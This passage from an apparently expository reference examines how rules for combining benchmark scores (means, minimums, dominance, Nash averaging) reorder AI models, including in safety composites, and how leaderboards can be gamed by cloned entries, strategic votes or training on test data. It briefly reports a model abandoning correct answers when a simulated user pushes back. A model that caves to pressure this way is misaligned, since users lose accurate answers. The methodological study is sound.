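Some pairs in the published ranking swap places when one metric is left out of the average. Leaving out step efficiency puts Qwen3.5-397B ahead of Kimi 2.5, which had led by 0.643 to 0.639. Leaving out the metric for choosing the right tools puts OSS-120B ahead of GPT-5-mini. These are fairly mild changes. Counting wins instead of averaging scores is a bigger change, and it swapped three pairs.

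Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, found larger shifts among 42 small models that process both images and text. Their score is the harmonic mean of seven measures, including accuracy, following instructions and keeping a correct answer when a user questions it. The harmonic mean is the number of measures divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low result pulls it down sharply. Switching to the arithmetic mean moved models by up to ten places. Yet the harmonic ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.94 with each of several alternatives, including the arithmetic one.

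Even with a correlation that high, the two means can rank quite a few pairs of models in opposite orders. Among the 17 models that companies offer as paid services, this happens for seven of 136 pairs, according to a count made for this reference. Three of the seven involve Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored only 0.078 for standing by correct answers. The order of Haiku and Qwen3.5-0.8B, a far smaller open model, also reverses.

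| | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.553 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.506 | 0.451 |

The results of FinTrace and PRISM-VLM differ less than 0.974 and "ten places" suggest, because 0.974 describes all pairs of models together and "ten places" describes only the model that moved most. The two papers also tested different changes, and leaving out one of nine metrics is a smaller change than switching from an arithmetic to a harmonic mean when some scores are close to zero.

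### The h-index on realistic citation records

Most of the case against the h-index also consists of constructed examples. Brito and Rodriguez Alonso (2020), in *The inconsistency of h-index*, tested it more systematically on 30 artificial citation records. They drew the citation counts from lognormal distributions, in which most papers have few citations and a small number have very many, as in real records. They compared each record's h-index with its number of papers above thresholds from 5 to 500 citations. The h-index agreed best with the number of papers above 100 citations, but many records were far from the trend. Total citations correlated strongly with the numbers of papers above 10 and above 50.

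This is evidence that the h-index is a poor substitute for counting highly cited papers, which is a different matter from how often it reverses two scientists. Their approach does help to show that reversals don't require strange records. If a scientist has N papers, the expected h-index is roughly the number h that solves

N × (share of papers with at least h citations) = h

In a constructed example, scientist X has 100 papers with a median of 7.4 citations, and scientist Y has 50 papers with a median of 12.2. Citations per paper are lognormal for both, with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm. The equation gives X an h-index of 18 and Y an h-index of 17. If both scientists quadruple their total number of papers and the distributions stay the same, X's h-index rises to 30 and Y's to 32. X has about a fifth more total citations than Y both before and after.

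### Reversals within measurement error

A reversal consists of two orders, and both of them need evidence. Two formulas applied to the same scores may print different orders, but one of those orders might not survive a fresh set of tasks. The paired bootstrap is a way to check:

1. Draw tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the old one.
2. Score both models on this same new set under both formulas.
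3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each model leads under each formula.

If A leads in at least 97.5% of the draws of tasks under one formula and B does under the other, the formulas really rank the two models in opposite orders. If either lead often flips between draws, the results don't establish that order, and the reversal may be due to which tasks happened to be in the test. Both models must be scored on the same tasks in each draw, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores and reveals little about which model is better.

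Park and Kim applied this method to their harmonic score, with 2,000 draws from 6,238 items. They could statistically distinguish 97% of the 861 pairs of models, and no model's rank was uncertain by more than three places, so a shift of ten places is far too large to be sampling noise. GPT-4.1 mini leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.576 to 0.570 on the harmonic mean but trails it by 0.624 to 0.635 on the arithmetic mean. This swap is weak evidence that the formulas disagree, because Park and Kim found the two models statistically indistinguishable on the harmonic score.

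Testing many pairs also produces false differences by chance. With a 5% error rate, 861 pairs of equally good models would produce about 43. After a strict correction for this, Park and Kim could still distinguish the models in 94.5% of their pairs.

Rankings from smaller tests are much less stable. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, shortened 15 benchmarks to about a third of their questions, selected using their quality measures. The Kendall correlation between the full and shortened rankings of 11 models was 0.93, which corresponds to two swaps among 55 pairs. In one swap, Qwen3-8B led Qwen2.5-72B by 64.3 to 63.4 on the full tests but trailed it by 75.5 to 81.9 on the short ones. When they repeatedly resampled the questions at the shorter length, the average correlation between the resulting rankings was only 0.69, which means that two such rankings order roughly 15% of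 pairs differently.

VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% margin of less than 1% for version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index by running some models more than ten times. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro's three-point lead over Opus 4.5 and the loss of that lead were both real. Opus's one-point lead in the new version is less certain, particularly since both scores are rounded. The Decoder's figures for GPT-5.2 also differ by one point, from 50 in January to 51 in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

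Rerunning a model on the same tasks shows how much its answers vary, but not how much its score depends on the choice of tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' methodology, the current index uses 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0, 70 for Terminal-Bench-Science and 40 for CritPt. In a rough calculation for this reference, the choice of tasks alone gives the index a 95% margin of nearly three points. The calculation leaves out AA-Briefcase and assumes a model that has the best October score on every other test and either always or never solves a given task. The error in the gap between two models is usually smaller, because both take the same tasks.

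A lead on a single test can rest on little evidence. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, a difference of about five tasks. Suppose the two models' results differed on 15 of the 66 tasks, with Astra ahead on ten and Fable on five. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 30% of the time. Elo ratings have the same problem. In one table in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks above Fable 5.1 by 1672 points to 1669, but their margins of error are 10 and 8 points. METR's reversal of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also within the error of the estimates.

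Resampling cannot detect a measure that captures the wrong thing. Haiku 4.5 fell below Qwen3.5-0.8B on the harmonic mean because it abandoned correct answers when a simulated user pressed it to reconsider. In most cases it did so before the user had suggested a wrong answer. When Park and Kim counted a failure only when the model adopted the suggested wrong answer, Haiku's score rose from 0.08 to 0.78. They call this corrected score an upper bound, because a model that abandons its answer early is never shown the suggestion. With the corrected score, Haiku's harmonic mean would be about 0.61, while Qwen's could not exceed 0.46 even with a perfect score on the same measure. Haiku would then rank higher on both the harmonic and arithmetic means.

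## Whether good results may offset bad ones, and whether to publish a total at all

In an average, good results on some tests can offset a bad result on another. This is most controversial in safety testing, where one bad result may mean that a model helps people build weapons. In the hypothetical example below, two models are tested on five hazards, and each score is the percentage of safe responses.

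| | Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99, 99, 99, 99, 20 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 20 |
| Model B | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The average ranks A first, while the geometric mean and the minimum rank B first. The three rules differ in how much high scores can offset a low one. If A's other scores stay at 99, it needs a fifth score above 4 to lead on the average, just over 34 to lead on the geometric mean, and above 80 to lead on the minimum.

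The geometric mean is an unreliable safeguard because it puts A far ahead (2.4 to 20) if we count unsafe responses instead of safe ones.

Whether compensation is acceptable depends largely on who chooses the prompts. If users ask about all five hazards equally often and every unsafe response does equal harm, A does less harm, with 168 unsafe responses per 1,000 prompts to B's 200, so the average is the right rule. But malicious users choose hazards deliberately, and one who wants help with the fifth gets it from A 80% of the time and from B 20% of the time. An attacker who would accept any kind of damage will look for the hazard where a model scores worst, so the right rule for that case is the minimum.

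### The minimum, leximin and pass marks

If A and B both score 15 on a sixth hazard, B's lead on the minimum becomes a tie, but adding a hazard on which both score the same can never put B behind. The minimum also satisfies part-whole consistency and IIA. It violates rescaling invariance because it depends on comparing scores across hazards. However, evaluators need less information to use the minimum than to use the average, since they have to know that 20 on one hazard is worse than 30 on another, but not how much worse.

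Ranking models by their lowest score ignores most of the results. A model that scores 21 on all five hazards ranks above A, although it is 78 points worse on four of them and only one point better on the fifth. That one point may be noise, because with 1,000 prompts per hazard, a score of 20 has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, and testing more hazards can lower it further but can't raise it.

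Leximin breaks ties in the lowest score by comparing the models' second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, and so on. If A and B both score 15 on a sixth hazard, A's second-lowest score is 20 and B's is 80, so B stays ahead. Leximin fully satisfies common-addition independence because identical scores cancel. It avoids reversals by making some advantages impossible to outweigh, as does Marchant's ranking by the highest citation count where two scientists differ.

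Leximin is even a scoring rule, though an extreme one, when the number of hazards is fixed and scores are whole numbers. With five hazards, we can give each score a penalty that is six times larger for every point lost, and rank the model with the smallest total penalty first. Five penalties for one score add up to less than one penalty for the score a point below it, so a model with a lower worst score always ranks lower.

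One way to use pass marks is to count the hazards on which each model passes. This is an ordinary scoring rule, and adding the same results to both models cannot reverse their order. With a pass mark of 50, B passes on five hazards and A on four.

Requiring a pass on every hazard is riskier. Suppose a leaderboard lists the models that pass everything above those that don't, and orders each group by average score. B ranks above A because A fails the fifth hazard. Both models then score 40 on a sixth, which is below the pass mark. B has now failed too, so A moves ahead with an average of 76 to B's 73.3. This violates common-addition independence, even though neither a pass mark nor an average can reverse the order by itself. Leaving all failed models unranked prevents the reversal, because B then loses its lead without A moving ahead.

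When letter grades are based on average scores and the grade boundaries are fixed, adding a hazard on which two models score the same can create or remove a tie, but it can't reverse their order. If the top grade starts at 80, A and B both receive it. After both score 70 on a sixth hazard, their averages are 81 and 78.3, and only A keeps the top grade. Grading each hazard separately and then averaging the grades also prevents such reversals, but it can rank models differently from their average scores. If the top band starts at 90 and the next at 80, a model with scores of 90 and 81 ranks above one with 89 and 89, even though its average score is lower.

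### How safety composites combine hazards

The industry consortium MLCommons has tried both approaches. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an early version that graded systems on seven hazards and used the lowest grade as the overall grade, to avoid overstating their safety. Five of 13 systems were rated high risk overall, but only three of them were high risk on every hazard. The other two had better grades on some hazards, but under this rule those grades could not raise the overall grade.

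The next version pools all responses. According to *AILuminate* (2025), it uses 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards and calculates the overall percentage of responses that violate its standard. Because the hazards have equal numbers of prompts, this is the plain average of the 12 hazard scores. The grade then depends on how a system compares with a reference built from two of the best small open models:

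| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose the reference rate is 20% for every hazard in the five-hazard example. A has 16.8% violating responses overall and B has 20%, so both get "Good" when the responses are pooled. If the overall grade were instead the lowest hazard grade, A would get "Poor", because its 80% rate on one hazard is four times the reference rate, and B would still get "Good".

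Pooling can hide a complete failure on one hazard. An MLCommons report on one system gives the grade boundaries for violent crimes as 10.9%, 32.6% and 65.1%, which implies a reference rate of about 21.7%. If the overall reference rate were the same, a system could respond unsafely to every prompt about one hazard and to 2% of the other prompts, and still be graded "Very Good" overall, with 10.2% of its responses unsafe. AILuminate also publishes separate grades for each hazard, and anyone who reads them would notice the failure.

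A practical argument for pooling is that errors in judging one hazard can determine the lowest grade but affect the total less. Human annotators checked 660 responses that the 2024 version's automatic evaluator had flagged as unsafe, and agreed with only 358 of the flags. *AILuminate* also counts every violation under the hazard that the prompt was about, even when the response is dangerous in another way, which can distort the hazard grades but not the pooled percentage.

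Under the 2024 rule, a new reference model can also reverse the order of two systems, because each hazard has its own reference rate. In a constructed example, the reference rate is 1% on two hazards. System X has violation rates of 0.5% and 3%, and system Y has 5% and 1%. Y's worst result is five times the reference rate, so it is graded high risk, while X's is three times the rate, so it is graded moderate-high. If a new reference model raises the first reference rate to 5%, Y's grade improves to moderate and it overtakes X. Pooling divides both systems' overall percentages by the same number, so a new reference can't reverse their order.

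The research group EuroSafeAI also averages. The totals for 17 models in its *Research Output* match the plain average of three scores. An A starts at 80, a B at 65 and a C at 50, and anything lower is a D.

| | Three scores | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59, 100, 68 | 76 | B |
| GPT-5.4 | 60, 100, 64 | 75 | B |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48, 96, 68 | 71 | B |
| Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | 50, 68, 63 | 60 | C |

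Four of the 17 models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, have a B overall despite a score below 50. Ranking by the minimum score instead would reverse 16 of the 136 pairs, by this report's count from the rounded scores. GPT-5.4 would overtake GPT-5.5 by 60 to 59. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent would overtake DeepSeek V4 Flash by 50 to 48 despite trailing by 28 points on the second score, which is a good argument against using the minimum.

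Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combines five tests. BBQ measures social bias, while HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and a set of attack prompts from Anthropic consist of harmful requests. XSTest also checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. If all five were averaged, low bias or helpfulness on harmless questions could offset dangerous answers. But dropping XSTest to prevent this would be a mistake, because a model that refused everything would do very well on the harmful requests.

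The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies, not models. Part of its material, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), rates how well five companies identify risks and also uses weighted averages.

| | Known risks (weight 40%) | Search for unknown risks (weight 20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 13% | 0% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 30% | 0% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 3% | 27% |

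Meta comes first although it does worse than Anthropic and OpenAI on known risks. Its total implies that it scores roughly 70% on the remaining 40% of the weight, which more than offsets that weakness. Ranking the companies by their lowest score would hardly help here, because four of the five score zero on the search for unknown risks.

The published average and the minimum also rank two models differently in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what developers disclose, not how safe their models are. In the 2023 scores of Bommasani and colleagues, BLOOMZ averages 52% over 13 areas and GPT-4 averages 47%. BLOOMZ scores 0% on both risks and mitigations, while GPT-4 scores 57% and 60%. GPT-4's lowest score in any area is 14%, so it ranks higher by the minimum.

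### Zero for a broken guardrail

In some capability tests, good results cannot offset certain failures within the same task. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office workflows, has guardrails, which are things the agent must not change or damage. Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the agent breaks any guardrail, and otherwise the percentage of objectives it completes. FrontierCode 2.0 gives zero to a software change that fails any blocking check. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that is not part of the Intelligence Index, gives zero to a task with any material hallucination.

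Within a task, this rule acts like the minimum when the same result is added to both agents' records. If both break the same new guardrail, both score zero and a lead becomes a tie. But scores are averaged across tasks, so good results in some tasks can offset violations in others. Suppose one agent completes every objective but breaks a guardrail in 30% of tasks, while another completes 65% of the objectives in each task and never breaks a guardrail. The first agent leads by 70 to 65.

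The index then also lets good results on other benchmarks offset a low score on AutomationBench-AA. That benchmark has a weight of 5%, so October's best score adds only 3.9 index points, and the top model would lose only those points by breaking a guardrail in every task. Although the zero-score rule removes all credit for a task, a high index total is therefore only weak evidence that a model respects guardrails.

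### Publishing the scores without a total

An evaluator can avoid the dispute by publishing every score and ranking one model above another only if the first is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. This relation, called dominance, satisfies all four requirements set out at the start because it compares two models separately on each test. A new test can't reverse a dominance ranking, even if the two models differ on it, though it can leave the pair unranked.

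The theorems about scoring rules don't apply to dominance because it does not have to rank every pair. In EuroSafeAI's scores, it leaves 62 of the 136 pairs of models unranked. This matters less to someone who only wants the best model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dominates every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a higher third score (71 to 68), so a buyer who cares only about these three scores can ignore the other 15 models.

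With more tests, dominance usually ranks fewer pairs. If two equally good models never tie and their results are independent from test to test, one wins every test a quarter of the time when there are three tests and once in 256 times when there are nine. Real results are less random, but among the five models from the long-document leaderboard shown earlier, dominance still ranks only GPT-4.1 above GPT-4.1 mini and leaves the other nine pairs unranked. GPT-4.1 does not dominate Llama 4 Maverick because it trails by 0.001 on one of the five tasks.

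Ignoring small deficits, an obvious remedy, can produce a cycle. In the next constructed example, the evaluators ignore any deficit of less than two points.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 63 | 61.5 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 63 | 61.5 |
| Model C | 61.5 | 60 | 63 |

A beats B by three points on the first test and trails by only 1.5 on each of the others, so A ranks above B. For the same reason, B ranks above C and C ranks above A.

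Stochastic dominance ranks more pairs by treating the tests as interchangeable. It compares the two models' lowest scores, then their second-lowest, and so on, and ranks one model above the other if it is never behind and is ahead at least once. Equivalently, the higher-ranked model reaches every possible threshold on at least as many tests. Every rule that converts scores to values with the same increasing function on all tests, then adds the values, also puts that model first, so the choice between adding squares, square roots or raw scores doesn't affect the order of that pair. Christoph Jansen and co-authors have extended the idea to comparisons where some measurements provide only an order and others also have meaningful differences.

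On EuroSafeAI's scores, stochastic dominance ranks 82 pairs instead of 74, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 now ranks above every other model. It overtakes Gemini 3.1 Pro because its first score, 74, is compared with Gemini's third score, 71. That comparison makes sense only if the two scores mean the same thing, so the extra rankings depend on that assumption. Models A and B from the five-hazard example remain unranked because B has the better lowest score and A has the better score in every other position.

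### Abilities that no benchmark measures

Even a full list of scores can be misleading if many tests measure the same thing. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, estimates how many separate abilities a set of benchmarks covers. The method uses the eigenvalues of the benchmarks' correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation in scores lies along each independent direction. With k benchmarks and eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ, the effective number of dimensions is

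k² / (λ₁² + … + λₖ²)

This is k if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. For 12 benchmarks and the better half of a set of 295 older open models, it is 4.8. For a broader collection of 31 benchmarks, it is 7.1.

Wang then asks how different two models with the same scores could be. The theory represents a model's abilities as a convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Suppose two shapes fit in a ball of radius R, and their widths agree to within ε in m directions that cover a space of d dimensions. Within that space, the shapes differ by at most

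ε + C × R × m^(−1/(d − 1))

where C depends on d and, weakly, on m. The reason is that a shape's width can't change much between neighbouring directions, so an unmeasured direction can't differ much from the nearest measured one. In more dimensions, it takes many more measurements to fill the gaps. With five dimensions, halving the second term requires about 16 times as many benchmarks. In directions outside the measured space, nothing limits the difference except the size of the ball.

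The theorem gives a worst-case limit, and Wang's numbers make it uninformative for the leaderboards in the paper. On the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, R is 5.05, so no two shapes in the ball can differ by more than 2R, or 10.1. Wang calculates a limit of 21.2 and calls any ranking with a smaller gap "structurally indeterminate". But a limit about twice the greatest possible difference can't be used to tell which rankings are reliable. The limits for the other two leaderboards also exceed 2R. Part of the problem seems to be an error in the largest angle between any direction and its nearest benchmark. Wang's formula can't give more than π/2 (about 1.57), but the published values range from 1.88 to 2.10.

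Wang also argues that a model can lose on every benchmark and still be more capable, if capability means the volume of its shape, which would undermine dominance. The paper supports this with theorems about shapes in three or more dimensions, but it assumes that the shapes are symmetric about their centres. If one symmetric convex shape is narrower than another in every direction, it fits inside the other and has a smaller volume. Wang's claim can therefore hold only if the losing model's shape is wider in some direction that no benchmark measures.

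In two dimensions, for example, a square 2 units wide and 2 units high has an area of 4, while a thin diagonal strip can be 2.2 units wide and 2.2 units high with an area close to zero. The square is smaller on both measurements but has much more area because it extends further along the other diagonal. For models, the theorem isn't needed, because it shows only that a model that loses on every test may be better at something nobody tested.

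Wang's experiments are better evidence that the choice of benchmarks matters. Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into two halves 500 times and compared the rankings. The top two models on one half changed places on the other in 45% of the splits, close to the 50% expected by chance. The best model on one half failed to come first on the other in 92% of the splits, but this figure overstates the disagreement because there were 148 models and many were close to the top.

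Another experiment tested a rule that expresses each score in standard deviations from the benchmark's average. In 200 random draws of 12 models, adding a model reversed the order of at least one pair in 98% of the draws under this rule, and in none under the plain average. A constructed example with two benchmarks and three models disproves Wang's claim that such reversals are impossible when the effective number of dimensions is at least the number of models minus one.

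| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 32 |
| Model Q | 40 | 32 |
| Model R | 50 | 26 |
| Added model | 50 | 90 |

The first three models' scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated, so there are two effective dimensions, as the claim requires. Q ranks above R at first. The added model greatly increases the spread of scores on the second benchmark, so Q's six-point lead there becomes only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and R moves ahead of Q.

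### Users still have to choose

The main objection to publishing no total is that people have to choose a model anyway. *AILuminate* gives a single overall grade to help nontechnical users with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. Someone who buys one of two unranked models has in effect decided that its strengths outweigh its weaknesses. If evaluators don't publish a total, a journalist or customer can easily calculate one, probably with equal weights that nobody has defended.

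This is a good reason to help people combine the scores, but not to give everyone the same combination. Evaluators could publish the weights at which the order of two models changes. In the five-hazard example, A has the higher weighted average if the fifth hazard gets less than about 24% of the weight. Equal weights give it 20%, so a user only slightly more worried about that hazard than about the others should choose B. The choice between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is much less sensitive to the weights. Gemini can lead only if its third score gets more than 57% of the weight, so most users of EuroSafeAI's scores would choose Sonnet without agreeing on exact weights.

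Users with a firm limit can apply it before weighting the scores. A hospital that won't accept a score below 50 on self-harm can rule out models below that limit and then average the remaining scores. A company that uses a model only to write software may not need that limit.

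## Which rules are hardest to game

A high rank attracts customers, so developers have a reason to choose their training data and leaderboard entries with the ranking rule in mind. No rule prevents this entirely. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that with three or more candidates, broad classes of voting rules are open to manipulation unless one voter alone decides the outcome. Evaluators can still choose a rule that makes the most likely kind of manipulation harder.

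This aim can conflict with IIA. A rule that satisfies IIA prevents developers from changing the order of two models by entering a third, but they can still train a model on the test questions. Mean win rate violates IIA, yet it is harder to game through such training than the average is.

### Duplicate models

In a constructed example, A beats B on three of five tasks. B's developer then enters a slightly weaker copy of B, which ranks just below B on every task.

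| | Three tasks | Two tasks | A's wins | B's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B | B, A | 3 | 2 |
| After | A, B, copy | B, copy, A | 6 | 7 |

B overtakes A because B beats the copy on all five tasks, while A beats it on only three. A's mean win rate stays at 60%, and B's rises from 40% to 70%. If B beat A on only one task, the developer would need four such copies. If B lost to A on every task, no number of copies would be enough.

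An exact copy of B would not help B here, because the two would tie everywhere and neither would gain a win. But Gordienko and colleagues use a version of mean win rate that counts a tie as a win for both models, so an exact copy would help B too.

Adding copies of a model doesn't change the order of A and B under the plain average or pairwise majority. Banning copies is less reliable than using one of these rules, because developers have good reasons to list several versions of a model, and those versions can change the order under other rules even if nobody intends it.

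Bradley–Terry ratings, which LMArena uses, have a similar weakness. In simulations based on the site's data, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found that entering one clone could raise a model by around eight places on some leaderboards, including the one for coding. The simulations counted the higher-ranked of the two copies, so part of the gain was luck. The models that gained most had close competitors, so a few extra points moved them past several others. Under an alternative method called YRWR, the average gain was about zero, though some models still rose by up to two places.

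*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested three attacks on LMArena data: voting strategically, entering extra models and submitting carefully chosen prompts. All three worked and were cheap and fast. For the main results, the researchers assumed that attackers can tell which anonymous model is which, and they did not try the attacks on the live rankings.

### Duplicate benchmarks

Averages have the opposite problem, because a duplicate benchmark gives one skill extra weight. This can reverse the order of two models even though no answers have changed, as in the earlier example of the benchmark split into two halves.

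Duplicating tasks can also reverse a ranking based on counting wins. In the example with five tasks, A leads B by 3 wins to 2, but duplicating the two tasks that B wins puts B ahead by 4 to 3, under both mean win rate and pairwise majority. Exact copies of models or benchmarks don't affect the minimum or dominance, because neither depends on how often a result appears.

Evaluators can easily add duplicates by accident, because two tests that look different may measure the same skill. On LMArena, users supply the prompts, so anyone can submit many similar prompts that suit a favourite model.

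### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to deal with both kinds of duplicate. For head-to-head results, it works as follows:

1. Two imaginary players each choose a model, or a set of probabilities for drawing one. The payoff is the log-odds that one player's model beats the other's.
2. The method finds an equilibrium, meaning probabilities that no opposing choice can beat on average. If there are several, it takes the one that spreads the probability most evenly.
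3. Each model's rating is its average log-odds of beating a model drawn with those probabilities.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The three models should get equal ratings. If someone adds an exact copy of C, averaging the log-odds gives B a rating of 1.15 and A a rating of −1.15, because B beats both versions of C and A loses to both. Nash averaging gives A and B a third of the probability each and splits the last third between C and its copy, so all the ratings stay at zero.

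For benchmarks, one player chooses models and the other chooses tasks on which those models do badly. A model's rating is its average score across tasks, weighted by how likely the second player is to choose each one. Adding an exact copy of a model or task therefore doesn't change the ratings. This guarantee is weaker than IIA, as the next constructed example shows.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Nash average without D | Nash average with D |
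|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| Model B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 72 |
| Model D | 65 | 100 | | 72 |

Without D, the second task is harder for both A and B, so it gets all the weight. Adding D moves 80% of the weight to the first task, because D does so well on the second. B is better than A on the first task, so B overtakes A. The guarantee doesn't apply here because D is not a copy of another model.

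Small changes in the data can also make the ratings jump. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a model's rating falls from 0 to about −1.5 when a second model goes from narrowly losing to a third model to narrowly beating it. Every model with a positive probability ties for first, which is awkward for a leaderboard. When they applied the method to 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best AI agents. They concluded that the set of games had favoured the agents.

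*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that if copied tasks are ignored, evaluators cannot give an important task more weight. It adds that the ratings may depend on just a few tasks even when many results are available. I think the first objection is serious for a general index, because the equilibrium puts weight on tasks where the listed models do badly, which may not be the ones users care about.

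Nash averaging works only for two players with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players, so a leaderboard like LMArena's can treat the prompt as a third player alongside the two models. The method uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint lottery over all the players' choices in which no player can gain on average by committing to one fixed choice in advance. A choice's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who switches to it, so it is never above zero. Many lotteries may qualify, so the method chooses among them by making the highest rating as low as possible, fixing the ratings this determines, and repeating the step for the rest.

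Marris and colleagues proved that these ratings always exist and are unique. An exact copy gets the same rating as the original and leaves all other ratings unchanged. A model that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. But the proof covers only exact copies, and the copy that helped B was slightly weaker. Computation is another limit. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its own equilibrium ratings can handle tens of thousands of prompts but only tens of models on ordinary hardware.

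*Metritocracy* deals with a related choice, how to pick a small set of metrics that represents a larger one. It defines two standards:

- **Positional representation** prevents under-representation. With a group size of 10, a model that ranks first on 23 of 100 metrics must rank first on at least two of the chosen ones. The same applies to being in the top two, the top three and so on.
- **Positional proportionality** also prevents over-representation. With a tolerance of 4 percentage points, a model that ranks first on 20% of all the metrics must rank first on 16% to 24% of the chosen ones, and again the same applies at every cutoff.

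For a given tolerance, the number of metrics that guarantees proportionality grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Proportionality also keeps every model's mean win rate from shifting by more than the tolerance, so with a tolerance of 4 points, two models more than 8 points apart can't swap places.

These standards make it harder to cherry-pick a subset that favours one model, but any duplication in the full set carries over to the subset. If 60 of the 100 metrics are copies of one coding test, a model that ranks first only on those 60 must rank first on 56% to 64% of the chosen metrics.

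### Training on the benchmark

In May 2026, Gordienko and colleagues compared how well four rules resist a developer who trains a model on benchmark data. They treat each task as a voter and training on its data as a bribe that moves the developer's model to the top of that task's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order. Voting theorists call this shift bribery. Each task has a fixed training cost, however far the model rises.

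Researchers have proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks that puts a model first is NP-hard under the Borda count and mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. This difficulty offers little practical protection against gaming. When all tasks cost the same, a fast method needs at most one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. The researchers also found the exact minimum for thousands of models on a laptop, and all their calculations took about two hours at most.

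The researchers treated each model in turn as a developer's. The table shows the median number of tasks the developer would have to train on to put its model first.

| | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

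A constructed example helps explain the difference. On each of 24 tasks, the leader scores 70% and beats 95 of 100 other models, while the developer's model scores 45% and beats 50. Training on a task raises the developer's model to 100% on that task. Under the average, the leader starts 600 points ahead in total and each trained task closes 55 of them, so the developer can overtake the leader by training on 11 tasks. Under mean win rate, the leader starts 1,080 wins ahead. Each trained task adds 50 wins for the developer's model and takes one from the leader, so the developer needs 22 tasks.

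If these two models were the only ones listed, 12 tasks would be enough under mean win rate. The other 99 models raise the number to 22 because the leader keeps its wins over them. This influence from other models violates IIA.

Models that are already strong need less training, and their developers probably have the most to gain from cheating. For the quarter of models with the highest average scores, the median on MMLU was 6.5 subjects when models were ranked by average score and 21 when they were ranked by mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the medians were 9 and 18 tasks. Many BIG-Bench Hard entries are variants from the same source, but keeping only the best model from each source still gave top-quarter medians of 7 and 13 tasks.

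Mean win rate is not always the hardest rule to game. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could put 0.5% of models first under mean win rate, but only 0.3% under pairwise majority. The average also looks better after adjusting for how much room a model has to improve, but it then scores 0.81 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 0.92 for mean win rate, where a higher score means harder to game.

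The study assumes, in the developer's favour, that training brings the score on a task to 100%, never lowers scores on other tasks, and affects no other model. In practice, leaked data may help only partly and may harm performance on other tasks.

It also assumes a fixed list of models, which rules out duplicates and so favours mean win rate. In the constructed example, if the developer also lists ten copies of the trained model that rank just below it on every task, the number of tasks needed falls from 22 to 18. With 48 copies, it falls to 11, the same as for the average, which the copies don't affect. An evaluator who can't control entries therefore can't rely on the medians for mean win rate.

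Gordienko and colleagues report that Stanford ranked models by mean score on its HELM Capabilities leaderboard in 2025 because mean win rate depends on which models are listed and is sensitive to small differences in scores. An argument for mean win rate is that it resists training on the test questions, but how much this matters depends on how common such cheating is. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Models that the researchers deliberately contaminated moved sharply, so the test can detect cheating, but it may miss a model that has also memorised the reworded questions.

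### Private variants at LMArena

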